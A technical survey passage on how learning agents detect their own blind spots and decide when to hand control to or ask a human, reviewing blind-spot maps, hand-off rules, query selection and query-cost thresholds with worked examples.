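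The rules also count any mismatch between the human's and the agent's actions near an ambulance as the agent's error, even if the human made the mistake or both actions were acceptable.

The simulator labels have a different weakness. If the demonstrations contain no trucks, the clone has no data on how this person drives near them, so it may predict their driving poorly even if they drive well. The method in effect treats situations the human did not demonstrate as situations the human cannot handle. That is reasonable if people demonstrate everything they are good at, but it could label a competent driver unsafe because they did not meet a truck during the demonstrations.

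### Estimating how often each party fails

Simulator data are easy to generate, but demonstrations are scarce. Suppose 20 per cent of 100,000 simulated states are human blind spots and 30 per cent of 1,000 demonstrated states are agent blind spots. The training data would contain 20,000 human blind spots and only 300 agent blind spots, so a classifier trained on them would greatly overestimate how often the human is riskier than the agent.

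To correct for this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate three shares of the real world: human blind spots, $\alpha_h$, agent blind spots, $\alpha_a$, and states where both can act safely, $\alpha_n$. They assume that the simulator contains only safe states and human blind spots, and that the demonstrations contain only safe states and agent blind spots. If $h$ is the share of simulator states labelled as human blind spots and $a$ is the share of demonstrated states labelled as agent blind spots, then

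$$h = \frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n} \qquad a = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n} \qquad \alpha_h+\alpha_a+\alpha_n = 1$$

With $h = 0.2$, the left-hand equation gives $\alpha_h = 0.25\,\alpha_n$. With $a = 0.3$, the middle equation gives $\alpha_a = 0.43\,\alpha_n$. The three shares add up to 1, so $1.68\,\alpha_n = 1$. About 60 per cent of the real world is safe for both, 15 per cent is a blind spot for the human and 26 per cent is a blind spot for the agent (figures rounded). The program oversamples the labelled data to match these shares and trains a random forest for each party.

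The estimates depend on each dataset containing blind spots at a realistic rate. If the demonstrator drove mostly near a hospital and the rate on ordinary roads were 10 per cent instead of 30, the agent's true share would be 8 per cent, less than a third of the estimate.

The equations also don't cover blind spots that the human and the agent share, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues exclude. An ambulance surrounded by trucks could be a shared blind spot, in which case neither dataset would contain it and no label would flag it.

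### Handing over control

At each step, the program computes the agent's predicted risk, $p_a$, and the human's, $p_h$. If $p_a \leq p_h$, the agent acts. Otherwise, the human does.

This rule needs no threshold, but it doesn't account for the size of the risks or the burden of interrupting someone. If the agent's risk is 2 per cent and the human's is 1 per cent, the human takes over for very little benefit. If the risks are 60 and 55 per cent, the human takes over although either would probably fail, and the rule has no option to stop the car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention other rules, such as favouring the agent whenever it can act or minimising the number of hand-offs.

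They tested the method on a new version of Catcher and on a simulated three-lane highway.

| | Catcher | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent trained on | Red and blue fruit, all the same size | Cars and trucks, no ambulances |
| Agent's blind spots | Large blue fruit | Nearby ambulances |
| Human's blind spots | Small red fruit | Nearby trucks |
| Distractors | 20 texture features | 20 tree features |

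The "human" was again a program. In Catcher, it trained on a version of the game with only blue fruit, so it had learned nothing about red fruit, as the labelling rules assume.

The researchers compared the learned hand-off with the agent alone, the human alone, and a baseline called optimal hand-off. For that baseline, they used reinforcement learning in the "real" version of each task to train a program that chooses between the agent's action and the human's. The program therefore learned from real-world rewards, which the blind-spot maps never use.

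In Catcher, the researchers varied the agent's share of the blind spots while keeping the combined total constant. The learned hand-off earned almost as much reward as the optimal one, while the agent and the human each earned much less alone. The driving results were similar, although every method's reward fell as agent blind spots became more common. Some states had so many ambulances that neither the agent nor the human had a safe action, so identifying the blind spot did not help.

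Without feature selection, the program associated red trees with the agent's blind spots. Every real road had red trees, so the program always handed control to the human, and the reward was no better than the human's alone. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, the learned hand-off matched the optimal one in both tasks.

The researchers then made the human in the driving task act at random some of the time. Rewards fell as the errors became more frequent, but the learned hand-off did better than every baseline, including the "optimal" one. It could beat the optimal hand-off because that one had been designed for a human who made no random errors, and it kept giving the human control after the errors began. The learned method gave the agent more control wherever both seemed able to act. The learned method is therefore robust to a change in the human, but a baseline retrained with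 the error-prone human would probably have done at least as well.

### Careless but safe demonstrators

Ramakrishnan's 2019 method deals with demonstrators who make harmful mistakes. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a milder fault on the original Catcher task. Their suboptimal oracle picks at random from the actions the acceptability function allows, instead of always choosing the best one, so it loses some reward. They also tested a suboptimal agent whose training in the simulator they had cut short.

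All four combinations used 50,000 labels from demonstrations:

| Oracle | Agent | Accuracy after combining labels | F1, seen states | F1, unseen states | Reward | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Suboptimal | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Suboptimal | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

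With an optimal agent, the careless oracle nearly doubled the accuracy of the combined labels, yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7.

The accuracy improved because carelessness made the safe states more alike. The optimal oracle's mismatches occurred in only some of the safe states, which caused the Dawid-Skene algorithm to make errors. A careless oracle produces some mismatches in every safe state and many more in blind spots, so the two classes are easier to separate when there are many labels. With few labels, the shares of mismatches in the two classes look too similar, and the careless oracle's data gave lower accuracy than the optimal oracle's.

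The reward fell because the algorithm underestimated the prior, which determines the map's threshold. This made the threshold too high, so the agent asked for help too rarely. With more labels, the algorithm was more certain about individual states, but its estimate of the prior was lower, so the agent earned less reward.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues confirmed that the threshold was at fault by measuring the ROC-AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. It was 0.6 with the optimal oracle's data, not much better than guessing, and 0.96 with the careless oracle's. The careless data had produced an excellent ranking of states, but the threshold split that ranking in the wrong place. When the researchers gave both maps the true prior, the one trained on careless data led to much higher reward.

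Nobody knows the true prior in a real task, so one proposed solution is to split the label budget. The agent uses 33 per cent of the labels for optimal demonstrations, which serve only to estimate the prior, and 67 per cent for careless ones, from which it learns which states are blind spots. With 50,000 labels, that is 16,500 optimal and 33,500 careless. With this split, the agent earned much more reward than it did with careless data alone.

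The remedy works partly because one error offsets another. The prior from optimal demonstrations is too high because the algorithm misclassifies many safe states as blind spots, and this makes the agent cautious. In another task, the same procedure could make the agent query the human far too often. The procedure also requires a demonstrator who can play perfectly on request and then vary their actions without doing harm, which a program can do easily but a person probably can't.

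### Undertrained agents

A suboptimal agent also creates mismatches. In some safe states it always takes a slightly worse action than the oracle, so every label is a mismatch and the algorithm cannot identify the state as safe. This raises the estimated prior, and with an optimal oracle the agent asks for help at 51.2 per cent of its steps. Much of its reward of 53.9 therefore comes from the oracle's decisions.

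The two agents also have different baseline rewards, because an undertrained agent chases bad fruit less effectively and so earns more than a fully trained one even if it never asks for help. Comparing rewards for the same agent is therefore safer. Replacing the optimal oracle with a careless one reduced the reward by 54.6 for the optimal agent and 36.2 for the suboptimal one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that relaxing both assumptions improved performance over relaxing either alone. Their figures support this only for the accuracy of the combined labels. With both relaxed, the reward was 17.7, which is between the results for relaxing one assumption at a time and well below the 44.9 earned when both the oracle and the agent were optimal.

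### Separating blind spots from other errors

The 2019 method attributes an error to a blind spot if a missing feature is active. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces this yes-or-no test with probabilities. Its Generative Error Model estimates which features an actor fails to perceive and how often the actor makes other mistakes. The actor can be an agent or a person, so the model could also apply to a demonstrator.

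The two kinds of error need different remedies. A driver who cannot see into the next lane needs a sensor or a warning light, while one who sees the car but reacts carelessly needs training or reminders.

The model describes how an actor might produce each action. A list $b$ marks the features the actor cannot perceive. Hiding those features from the true state leaves the actor's observation, $o$. The actor fills the gaps with assumptions, which gives an assumed state $s'$. It then takes the best action for $s'$ with probability $1-\eta$ and a random action with probability $\eta$, called the execution noise. Bayes' rule turns the observed actions $a_i$ into a probability for each combination of hidden features and noise:

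$$P(b,\eta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid o_i)\,\pi^*(a_i \mid s',\eta)$$

Suppose an actor should approach green objects and avoid red ones. It meets ten of each and approaches all the green ones and nine of the red ones. One explanation is that it cannot see colour, assumes everything is green and acts at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of its random choices are also to approach, so it approaches any object with probability 0.95, and the probability of the data is $0.95^{19} \times 0.05$, or about 0.02. Another explanation is that it sees colour but acts at random 40 per cent of the time, so it chooses correctly with probability 0.8. The probability of the data is then $0.8^{11} \times 0.2^{9}$, which is about 430,000 times smaller. Colour blindness is the better explanation because all nine mistakes are with red objects. If the actor had made two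 mistakes with each colour, carelessness would be the better explanation by an even larger factor.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried a similar task on a 10-by-10 grid, with an agent that could not see colour and took random actions 10 per cent of the time. After 100 observed actions, the model assigned a probability of 70 per cent to the correct list of hidden features. It was worse at estimating noise, with 40 per cent as the most likely level instead of the true 10 per cent. Including noise in the model was still useful, because when the agent acted at random 30 per cent of the time, a version with noise fixed at 1 per cent wrongly attributed the random actions to extra blind spots.

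In a second experiment, human participants studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen, with a one-minute reminder after every five. The researchers had made the salt and sugar impossible to tell apart. Of 2,420 recorded actions, about 24 per cent were errors, with 7 per cent involving salt or sugar and 17 per cent having other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient.

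The model had to identify which of 14 ingredient locations each participant misperceived, allowing up to three. It found the exact combination about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a random guess among the 470 possibilities. It did nearly as well as a version that was given the participants' approximate noise level, and better than one that assumed almost no noise. It inferred that people most often mistook the salt for sugar.

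This is evidence that the method can find human blind spots among ordinary mistakes, although it failed to identify the exact combination in most cases. The experiment examined the participants' own blind spots, so it does not show how well people would label an agent's mistakes.

The model also requires an observer who knows every relevant feature and the best action in every state. Engineers can meet this condition in a mock kitchen or a simulator. On a real road, they would need to know the missing feature already, or at least list it as a candidate. Even then, they may not be able to tell from the data whether there is a blind spot, because a blind spot with little noise can produce actions similar to those produced by a lot of noise alone. Ramakrishnan and colleagues recommend strong prior assumptions for such cases.

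### When a learner should rely on an imperfect expert

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a learner can consult an imperfect expert throughout training. It compares five methods on four simulated tasks: flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling the water levels in four tanks, heating a glass furnace, and making a cheetah-like robot run. The experts were hand-designed controllers, and the learners received rewards as they trained. The table gives typical returns, where higher is better.

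| Method | Aircraft | Tanks | Furnace | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
| Learner without an expert | −6,099 | 243 | 5,406 | 667 |
| IBRL: take whichever action has the higher estimated Q-value | 9,536 | 239 | 5,413 | 814 |
| JSRL-curriculum: the expert starts each run and hands over earlier as training continues | 9,291 | 239 | 5,405 | 818 |
| JSRL-training-time: the expert acts only in the first part of training | 9,651 | 237 | 5,409 | 774 |
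| Residual SAC: add a limited correction to the expert's action | 3,211 | 250 | 5,424 | 739 |
| EDGE: choose at random, favouring the action with the better cautious estimate | 9,409 | 243 | 5,416 | 751 |

No method was best everywhere. Residual SAC did well on the tanks, where the expert needed little correction. On the aircraft, the expert's errors were too large for residual SAC's limited correction to fix, and the result was worse than the expert alone.

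In IBRL, the learner takes the expert's action whenever that action has the higher estimated value. It then gets no new information about its own action, so a wrong estimate can persist. Berthelot and colleagues call this a critic blind spot, though it concerns untried actions rather than states that look alike. On the tanks, it left IBRL slightly behind the learner without an expert (p = 0.031), but it did not appear on the furnace.

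JSRL-training-time had the best result on the aircraft with a well-tuned expert, but its return fell to −6,590 when the expert's settings were spoiled during training, compared with −4,745 for EDGE. Both returns are far below what the original expert achieved alone.

Berthelot and colleagues turn these results into a rule for choosing a method. If the expert earns at least 90 per cent of what a learner could achieve without it, they recommend Residual SAC. If it earns less than about 60 per cent and failures do not end the run, they recommend IBRL or JSRL-curriculum. If the expert may be badly tuned during training, they favour JSRL-curriculum or EDGE, which keep using it. Residual SAC was the most robust to disturbances after deployment, such as noisy sensors. They found no good general choice when both problems occur.

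They also advise using the expert unchanged on the tanks and the furnace, saying that no method beat it. That is roughly true of the tanks, but it is hard to reconcile with their own figures for the furnace, where the expert earned 4,315 and every learner earned more than 5,400.

The rule does not apply directly to blind spots. These learners could use rewards to check whether the expert's action had worked, whereas the agent in the 2019 hand-off experiments had only demonstrations from outside its simulator.

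However, Berthelot and colleagues report one result that bears on hidden features. They gave the learners access to the expert's internal memory, and without it EDGE lost about 70 per cent of its return on the aircraft task. The aircraft's controller keeps a running total of past errors, so it can act differently in two states that look identical to a learner without that total.

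## Choosing which states to ask about

A demonstrator's time is limited, so before deployment engineers must choose which states the demonstrator will label, and during execution the agent must choose when to stop and ask. Ramakrishnan and colleagues collected labels from whole rounds of play or from random states, without using early answers to choose later questions. As a result, many of their labels in Catcher came from the left side of the screen, where the agent has no blind spots.

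### Searching groups of inputs for errors

The classifier search that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2016 does use early answers to choose later questions. Engineers start with a trained classifier, a set of unlabelled inputs and a limit on the number of questions. They pick a class in which mistakes are costly, such as "cat" in the example of the white dog, and search only the inputs that the classifier assigned to that class with high confidence (above 65 per cent in the experiments). The utility of a question about input $x$ is

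$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the classifier was wrong}] - \gamma \times \text{cost}(x)$$

The first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.2$ and gave every image a cost of 1, so a question scored 0.8 if it found an error and −0.2 if it didn't.

The program first sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. After one question about each group, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest value of

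$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the group's average utility so far, $n_i$ is the number of questions about that group and $n$ is the total number of questions. The square root is a bonus for groups the program has hardly tried. The groups in this example come from the paper's image experiment, but the counts are invented:

| Group | Questions | Errors found | Average utility | Bonus | Total |
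|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White chihuahuas | 6 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| White cats | 4 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Brown dogs | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.58 | 1.88 |

The next question is about a brown dog. White chihuahuas have produced errors more often, but two answers are too few to rule out a higher error rate for brown dogs.

The expected reward from asking about a group changes over time, because the program never asks about the same input twice and a group can run out of errors. Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that each option's expected reward stays the same, so Lakkaraju and colleagues give old answers less weight as fewer inputs remain in the group. After five questions about a group of ten inputs, the first answer has 5/9 of its original weight.

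This version had the lowest regret (the utility lost compared with the best possible choice of groups) on three of four datasets. On the fourth, Amazon reviews, a standard bandit algorithm with a well-chosen discount did slightly better. The full method also beat asking about the inputs the classifier was least confident about and asking about those least like the training data.

### Choosing states for an agent to learn from

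An agent has to reach a state before anyone can judge what it does there, whereas a program can pick any image from a set. One workaround would be to record supervised drives, group the recorded moments by vehicle size and road type, and let a bandit algorithm choose which ones a human reviews. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not try this, and it would still cover only the states in the recordings.

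A program can also choose states while the agent acts. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) modifies DAgger, in which the expert labels every state the learner visits. The modified version, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. While the network predicts agreement, the learner drives and the program requests no labels. When the network predicts disagreement, the expert takes over and the program adds the expert's actions to the training data. The program then retrains both networks and repeats the process.

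Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based controller as the expert. It needed fewer queries than DAgger, and its policy drove more laps without crashing.

Selecting states this way can miss blind spots. If the network wrongly predicts agreement beside large white vehicles, the program never requests the labels that would correct it. Some queries should therefore go to states that look safe.

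Selection also distorts the estimated share of blind spots, which sets the threshold of the blind-spot map. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are blind spots, and a program picks 100 suspicious states that include 40 of them. Blind spots then make up 40 per cent of the labelled states but only 5 per cent of all states. A threshold set to match the 40 per cent figure would flag 400 of the 1,000 states. A separate random sample would avoid this error but use part of the query budget.

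### Finding the decisions that change the outcome

*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) allocates a fixed budget of expert input to individual decisions within a task. It studies language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as querying a database or running shell commands. Retrying can fix an agent's slips, but not failures caused by missing knowledge. An expert can supply that knowledge, but most steps in a failed run did not affect the outcome.

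To find the steps that did, the program runs the agent eight times on the same task. It looks for states that several runs reached and in which they chose different actions, and ignores any action that only one run chose. It then calculates the mutual information between the action $A$ and the final outcome $O$:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(O \mid A=a)$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how unpredictable something is. The score is therefore the amount by which knowing the action makes the outcome easier to predict. Suppose four of the eight runs choose action X, four choose Y, and each run ends in outcome P or Q:

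| Outcomes after X | Outcomes after Y | Entropy of the action | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 P | 4 P | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 3 P, 1 Q | 1 P, 3 Q | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 4 P | 4 Q | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The agent is equally undecided in all three cases, but its choice matters most in the last. Computing the score does not require knowing whether P or Q is correct, and both may be wrong. A score based on success instead of the outcome would be zero whenever all eight runs failed, which is when the agent most needs help. In a crafting game, every run had failed on 20 of the 49 tasks that the program selected for one model.

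The program keeps the best-scoring decision from each task and sends the top ones to the expert together. The expert writes a short rule and describes the mistake it prevents. Later, the agent first attempts a task without the rule. If the attempt fails and shows signs of that mistake, the agent tries again with the rule. Accuracy improved in all 16 combinations of four benchmarks and four models, by 11.7 percentage points on average. In these experiments, a language model, Claude Opus, stood in for a human specialist. The experiments did not test how well people would write such rules or how long it would take them.

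Using mutual information to choose states would not find the blind spot for ambulances, because a car that has learned to pass every large white vehicle makes the same choice on every run, leaving no alternatives to compare. Adding a little randomness would hardly help. Liu and colleagues calculate that an action the agent takes a tenth of the time has only a 19 per cent chance of appearing in at least two of eight runs. The method also assumes that an action's chances of leading to each outcome are the same whenever the agent records the same observation. This assumption fails when different states look the same to the agent.

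### When a question is worth its cost

Once the agent is deployed, the choice is between acting alone and asking. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's action fails in the current situation, $L$ the expected loss if it does, and $c$ the cost of a query in the same units as reward. An agent that acts alone expects to lose $pL$. If it asks and the human answers correctly, it loses only $c$. It should therefore ask when

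$$pL > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a failure carries a penalty of 100, as in both test games, and a query carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask whenever the probability of failure is above 0.01.

Human mistakes raise the threshold for asking. If the human's answer leads to the same loss $L$ with probability $q$, the expected loss from asking is $c + qL$, and the agent should ask only when $p > q + c/L$. With $q = 0.02$, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If the human is more likely to fail than the agent, asking is not worthwhile even when $c = 0$.

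The blind-spot map estimates the probability that the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks this way, however rare, so its output cannot be used directly as $p$. Suppose the map correctly gives large white vehicles a probability of 1, but only one in a thousand is an ambulance, and hitting an ambulance means a loss of 100 units. The probability of failure is then 0.001, and the expected loss is 0.1. Under the cost rule, the agent should drive on without asking, although the state is certainly a blind spot. If the loss were 10,000 units, the expected loss would be 10 and the agent should ask.

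If the labels came from direct judgements of the agent's actions, a rough correction is to multiply the map's probability by $b$, the rate at which blind spots receive unacceptable labels. In the earlier Catcher example, $b$ was 0.29, so the agent should ask when the map's probability is above 0.01/0.29, or about 0.034. But $b$ is an average over all blind spots, so this correction overestimates the risk where the danger is rarer than usual and underestimates it where the danger is more common.

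### Matching a share and weighing a cost

Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities would let an agent weigh the risk of an error against the burden of querying a human, and that engineers could change the threshold if errors were more serious. In their experiments, they set the threshold only to match the estimated share of blind spots, without accounting for the loss from an error.

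Suppose an agent visits 1,000 states once each, and its action always fails in a blind spot, so the map's probability equals $p$. The probability is 0.8 in 40 states, 0.1 in 160 and 0.0025 in the other 800. The expected number of blind spots is 32 + 16 + 2 = 50, or 5% of the states, so a threshold that matches this share flags the 50 riskiest states. Each query carries a penalty of 1 and always gets a correct answer.

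| Rule | Queries, loss of 100 | Total cost, loss of 100 | Queries, loss of 5 | Total cost, loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 250 |
| Match the share of blind spots | 50 | 1,750 | 50 | 135 |
| Cost rule | 200 | 400 | 40 | 130 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Matching the share costs more than four times as much as the cost rule when the loss is 100, and more than asking every time. When the loss is 5, it happens to flag almost the right number of states.

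The cost rule needs true probabilities, but the random forest doesn't produce them after oversampling. If oversampling has multiplied the odds by 19, as in the earlier example, a true probability of 0.01 becomes a score of about 0.16. Applying the 0.01 threshold to the raw scores would make the agent ask whenever the true probability exceeded about 0.0005, which in most tasks would mean asking almost all the time.

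The loss in the formula should be the loss from the current action, given that the agent can still ask later. For example, a paddle three steps away from a bad fruit can safely move one step closer if it can ask again before the next move. Using the loss from acting alone for the rest of the round would make the agent ask too early.

### Uncertainty, disagreement, novelty and risk

Calibrated probabilities of failure are hard to obtain, so many agents use a substitute. SafeDAgger uses a network that predicts how much the learner's action will differ from the expert's, and the same network can trigger a handover of control after training. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that any fixed limit on this difference will be too strict on an open road or too loose beside a wall.

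EnsembleDAgger adds a measure of the learner's uncertainty, which is the variance among the actions proposed by several networks (ten in one experiment). The learner may act only if this variance is below a threshold and the networks' average action is close enough to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires the expert's action, so the method makes training safer but still needs an expert available when the variance is low.

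Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance upright. They set each condition's threshold so that the learner could act alone in the same share of all states. The doubt condition let the learner act in states similar to its training data, while the other condition also let it act in scattered states where it agreed with the expert by chance.

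Doubt can stand in for danger only if experts avoid dangerous states, so that unfamiliar states tend to be close to failure. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that familiar states can also be dangerous. A robot that feeds people has often held a spoon near someone's mouth, but the movement still requires precision. Their robot therefore asks for help if a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is the same variance between networks that Menda and colleagues call doubt. Risk is

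$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\text{goal}}$ estimates the robot's chance of completing the task, with a discount for delay. The program learns it from recorded steps by the human and the robot, and a marker that shows when the task is complete.

On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot succeeded in all 20 runs when it could ask for help. A version without the novelty signal succeeded in 12, and one without the risk signal in 18. Each version had also used its own signals to collect training data, so the differences reflect both how well the robots had learned and when they asked for help.

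These signals differ in how they respond to a missing feature:

| Signal | What it measures | Value beside an ambulance that looks like a white car |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How evenly the policy spreads its choice among actions | Low, because passing was always right in training |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several networks' outputs differ | Low, because all the networks learned from the same harmless vehicles |
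| Novelty | How unlike the training data the state is | Low, because large white vehicles were common |
| Predicted difference from the expert | Whether the expert would act differently | Can be high if the training data include real ambulances |
| Predicted risk | The chance of failure | Can be high if the training data include real failures |

All five signals depend only on what the agent observes, so none of them can distinguish the ambulance from the white car. The last two can rise for both vehicles, as the blind-spot map's output does, if they are trained on real-world data. If they were trained in the simulator, they would stay low like the first three.

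Training on real-world data does not make ensemble disagreement a reliable way to find blind spots. Suppose ten networks learn to predict failure from human labels, and a tenth of large white vehicles are ambulances. After a few labels, the networks' estimates might range from 2 to 25 per cent. After thousands, all ten would be close to 10 per cent. Their disagreement would be almost zero, although the expected loss from driving on would be 10 units, ten times the penalty for a query. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, from aleatoric uncertainty, which does not. An agent whose inputs don't distinguish ambulances from other large white vehicles faces aleatoric uncertainty, but ensemble disagreement mainly measures epistemic uncertainty.

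Novelty can reveal a hidden feature if that feature affects what the agent observes over time. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated walking robot three or five times heavier. The scene looked nearly unchanged, and the robot's planner still assigned high confidence to actions that no longer worked. But a network that encoded short sequences of images separated normal from altered conditions well enough for simple statistical models to detect the change.

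Detecting the change did not show how the robot should walk. Penalising risky plans and retraining the controller either failed to improve its walking or made it worse under normal conditions. An agent that can ask a human has an advantage, because the human can supply the missing action. But asking about every change would waste queries on those that leave the agent's usual action acceptable.

### From a target query rate to a threshold

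A supervisor's availability sometimes limits how often the robot can ask for help. If the supervisor can respond at 1 per cent of steps, engineers need the threshold that produces that rate. For a target rate $\alpha$, ThriftyDAgger sets the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the scores in states the robot has already visited. With 10,000 recorded scores and a target of 1 per cent, 100 scores exceed the threshold.

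In the ring task with a 1 per cent target, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. Hoque and colleagues describe both as approximately within the budget. Together they total 1.94 per cent, almost twice the target, because the target applies to each signal separately.

The human can also do a large share of the work even when the robot rarely requests help. Once the human takes over, the robot regains control only if its risk falls below the median of past scores and its proposed action is close to the human's. This condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, which prevents control from switching rapidly. In successful runs after training, the robot made 1.35 requests per run, at about 1.3 per cent of steps, but the human controlled about 20 per cent of steps.

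Longer interventions can still be easier on the human. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

$$\text{burden} = \text{interventions} \times (\text{switching delay} + \text{actions per intervention})$$

If switching takes the equivalent of 5 steps, ten interventions of 4 actions have a burden of 90, while two interventions of 20 actions have a burden of 50, even though both involve 40 actions of steering.

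A quantile fixes how often the agent would have asked in the past. If the agent moves to a town with twice as many risky junctions, it will ask more often than planned. The quantile also implies how much reward each query uses up, and this figure may be far from the true one. Suppose the 99th percentile of past failure probabilities is 0.2 and a failure loses 100 units of reward. The agent then acts alone when its expected loss is as high as 20 units, as if a query reduced reward by 20. If a query reduces reward by only 1, the agent acts alone in states where an answer would save up to 20 units, so adding a second supervisor would probably be worthwhile.

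### A fixed number of pieces of advice

A stricter limit is a fixed total. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that teaches another by suggesting actions, but only a set number of times. They compared four ways of spending the advice:

| Strategy | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states the student meets |
| Importance advising | When the state's importance exceeds a threshold |
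| Mistake correcting | When the state is important and the student announces a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When the state is important and the teacher predicts a wrong action |

Torrey and Taylor computed importance from the teacher's Q-values, so the student's ignorance does not affect it.

In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same features, importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting when the teacher predicted the student's actions with about 80 per cent accuracy or more. When teacher and student used different features, accuracy could fall to 61 per cent, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, a simpler task in which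 a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the budget was 100 and the strategies differed less.

The comparison slightly favours the strategies with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, while early advising had no setting to tune. A real teacher would have to choose a threshold in advance.

These students learn from advice, so an early suggestion can improve every later game. An agent with a blind-spot map keeps its policy unchanged, so an answer helps it only at the step where it asked. It gains nothing extra from asking early and should save its questions for the states with the largest expected losses. Mistake correcting is the closest to this approach, but it requires the teacher to watch every step, which is impractical for a human. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016) accounts for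 the teacher's attention separately and proposes that student and teacher decide jointly when the teacher gives advice.

The choice of teacher matters as well. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that average score alone was not enough to choose a good adviser in Pac-Man, because the variation in the teacher's score relative to its average also mattered.

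### Predicting the value of an answer

Importance and risk depend on the state, but a question is useful only if the answer changes what the agent does. An unfamiliar state may have an obvious best action, while in a familiar one the choice may be very close. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the agent predict the possible answers before it asks. For each one, the agent works out what it would do and how much reward would follow. The average gain over acting without advice is the predicted value of asking, $\hat{\Delta}$. The agent asks only if

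$$\hat{\Delta} - \beta \geq c$$

where $\beta$ is a margin for error in the prediction.

Suppose the agent's planned action is worth 8 units. It predicts a 70 per cent chance that the adviser will suggest an action worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that the adviser will suggest the agent's own plan. The expected gain from asking is 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 units. If the penalty for a query is 1 unit, the net gain is 0.4, so the agent asks if the required margin is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

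Shihab and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks in BabyAI, a simulated world in which an agent follows simple instructions. The advisers were two Qwen language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the task was to go to a named object, the agent's average return rose from 0.093 without advice to about 0.12, with 75 to 82 queries over 60 episodes. Asking at every step took about 3,400 queries and lowered the return to 0.056 with the smaller model, because the adviser was often wrong and its suggestions overrode an improving policy. On the other task, the rule brought no gain.

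The rule's advantage seems to have come from asking a small number of questions, with little effect from when the agent asked them. When Shihab and colleagues gave other strategies the same number of queries, the rule beat random timing in only one of four combinations of task and adviser, and it never did significantly better than asking early in each episode. These agents were still learning, as Torrey and Taylor's students were, so early advice had lasting effects that it would not have on an agent with a fixed policy.

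The margin with a mathematical guarantee was so large that the agent never asked. The smaller margin used in the main results was meant to cover 90 per cent of prediction errors, but it covered only 47 per cent in cases where advice had a positive predicted value. A revised margin raised this to 85 per cent but did not measurably increase the agent's return.

For blind spots, the method has a more basic weakness, because the agent judges advice by its own value estimates. A car that has learned to value continuing to drive above pulling over would predict no gain from being told to pull over, so it would not ask. It would also reject unsolicited advice to pull over, since the method lets an agent follow a suggestion only if the agent rates the suggestion at least as highly as its own plan. A blind-spot map avoids this problem because its estimates of failure come from human judgements.

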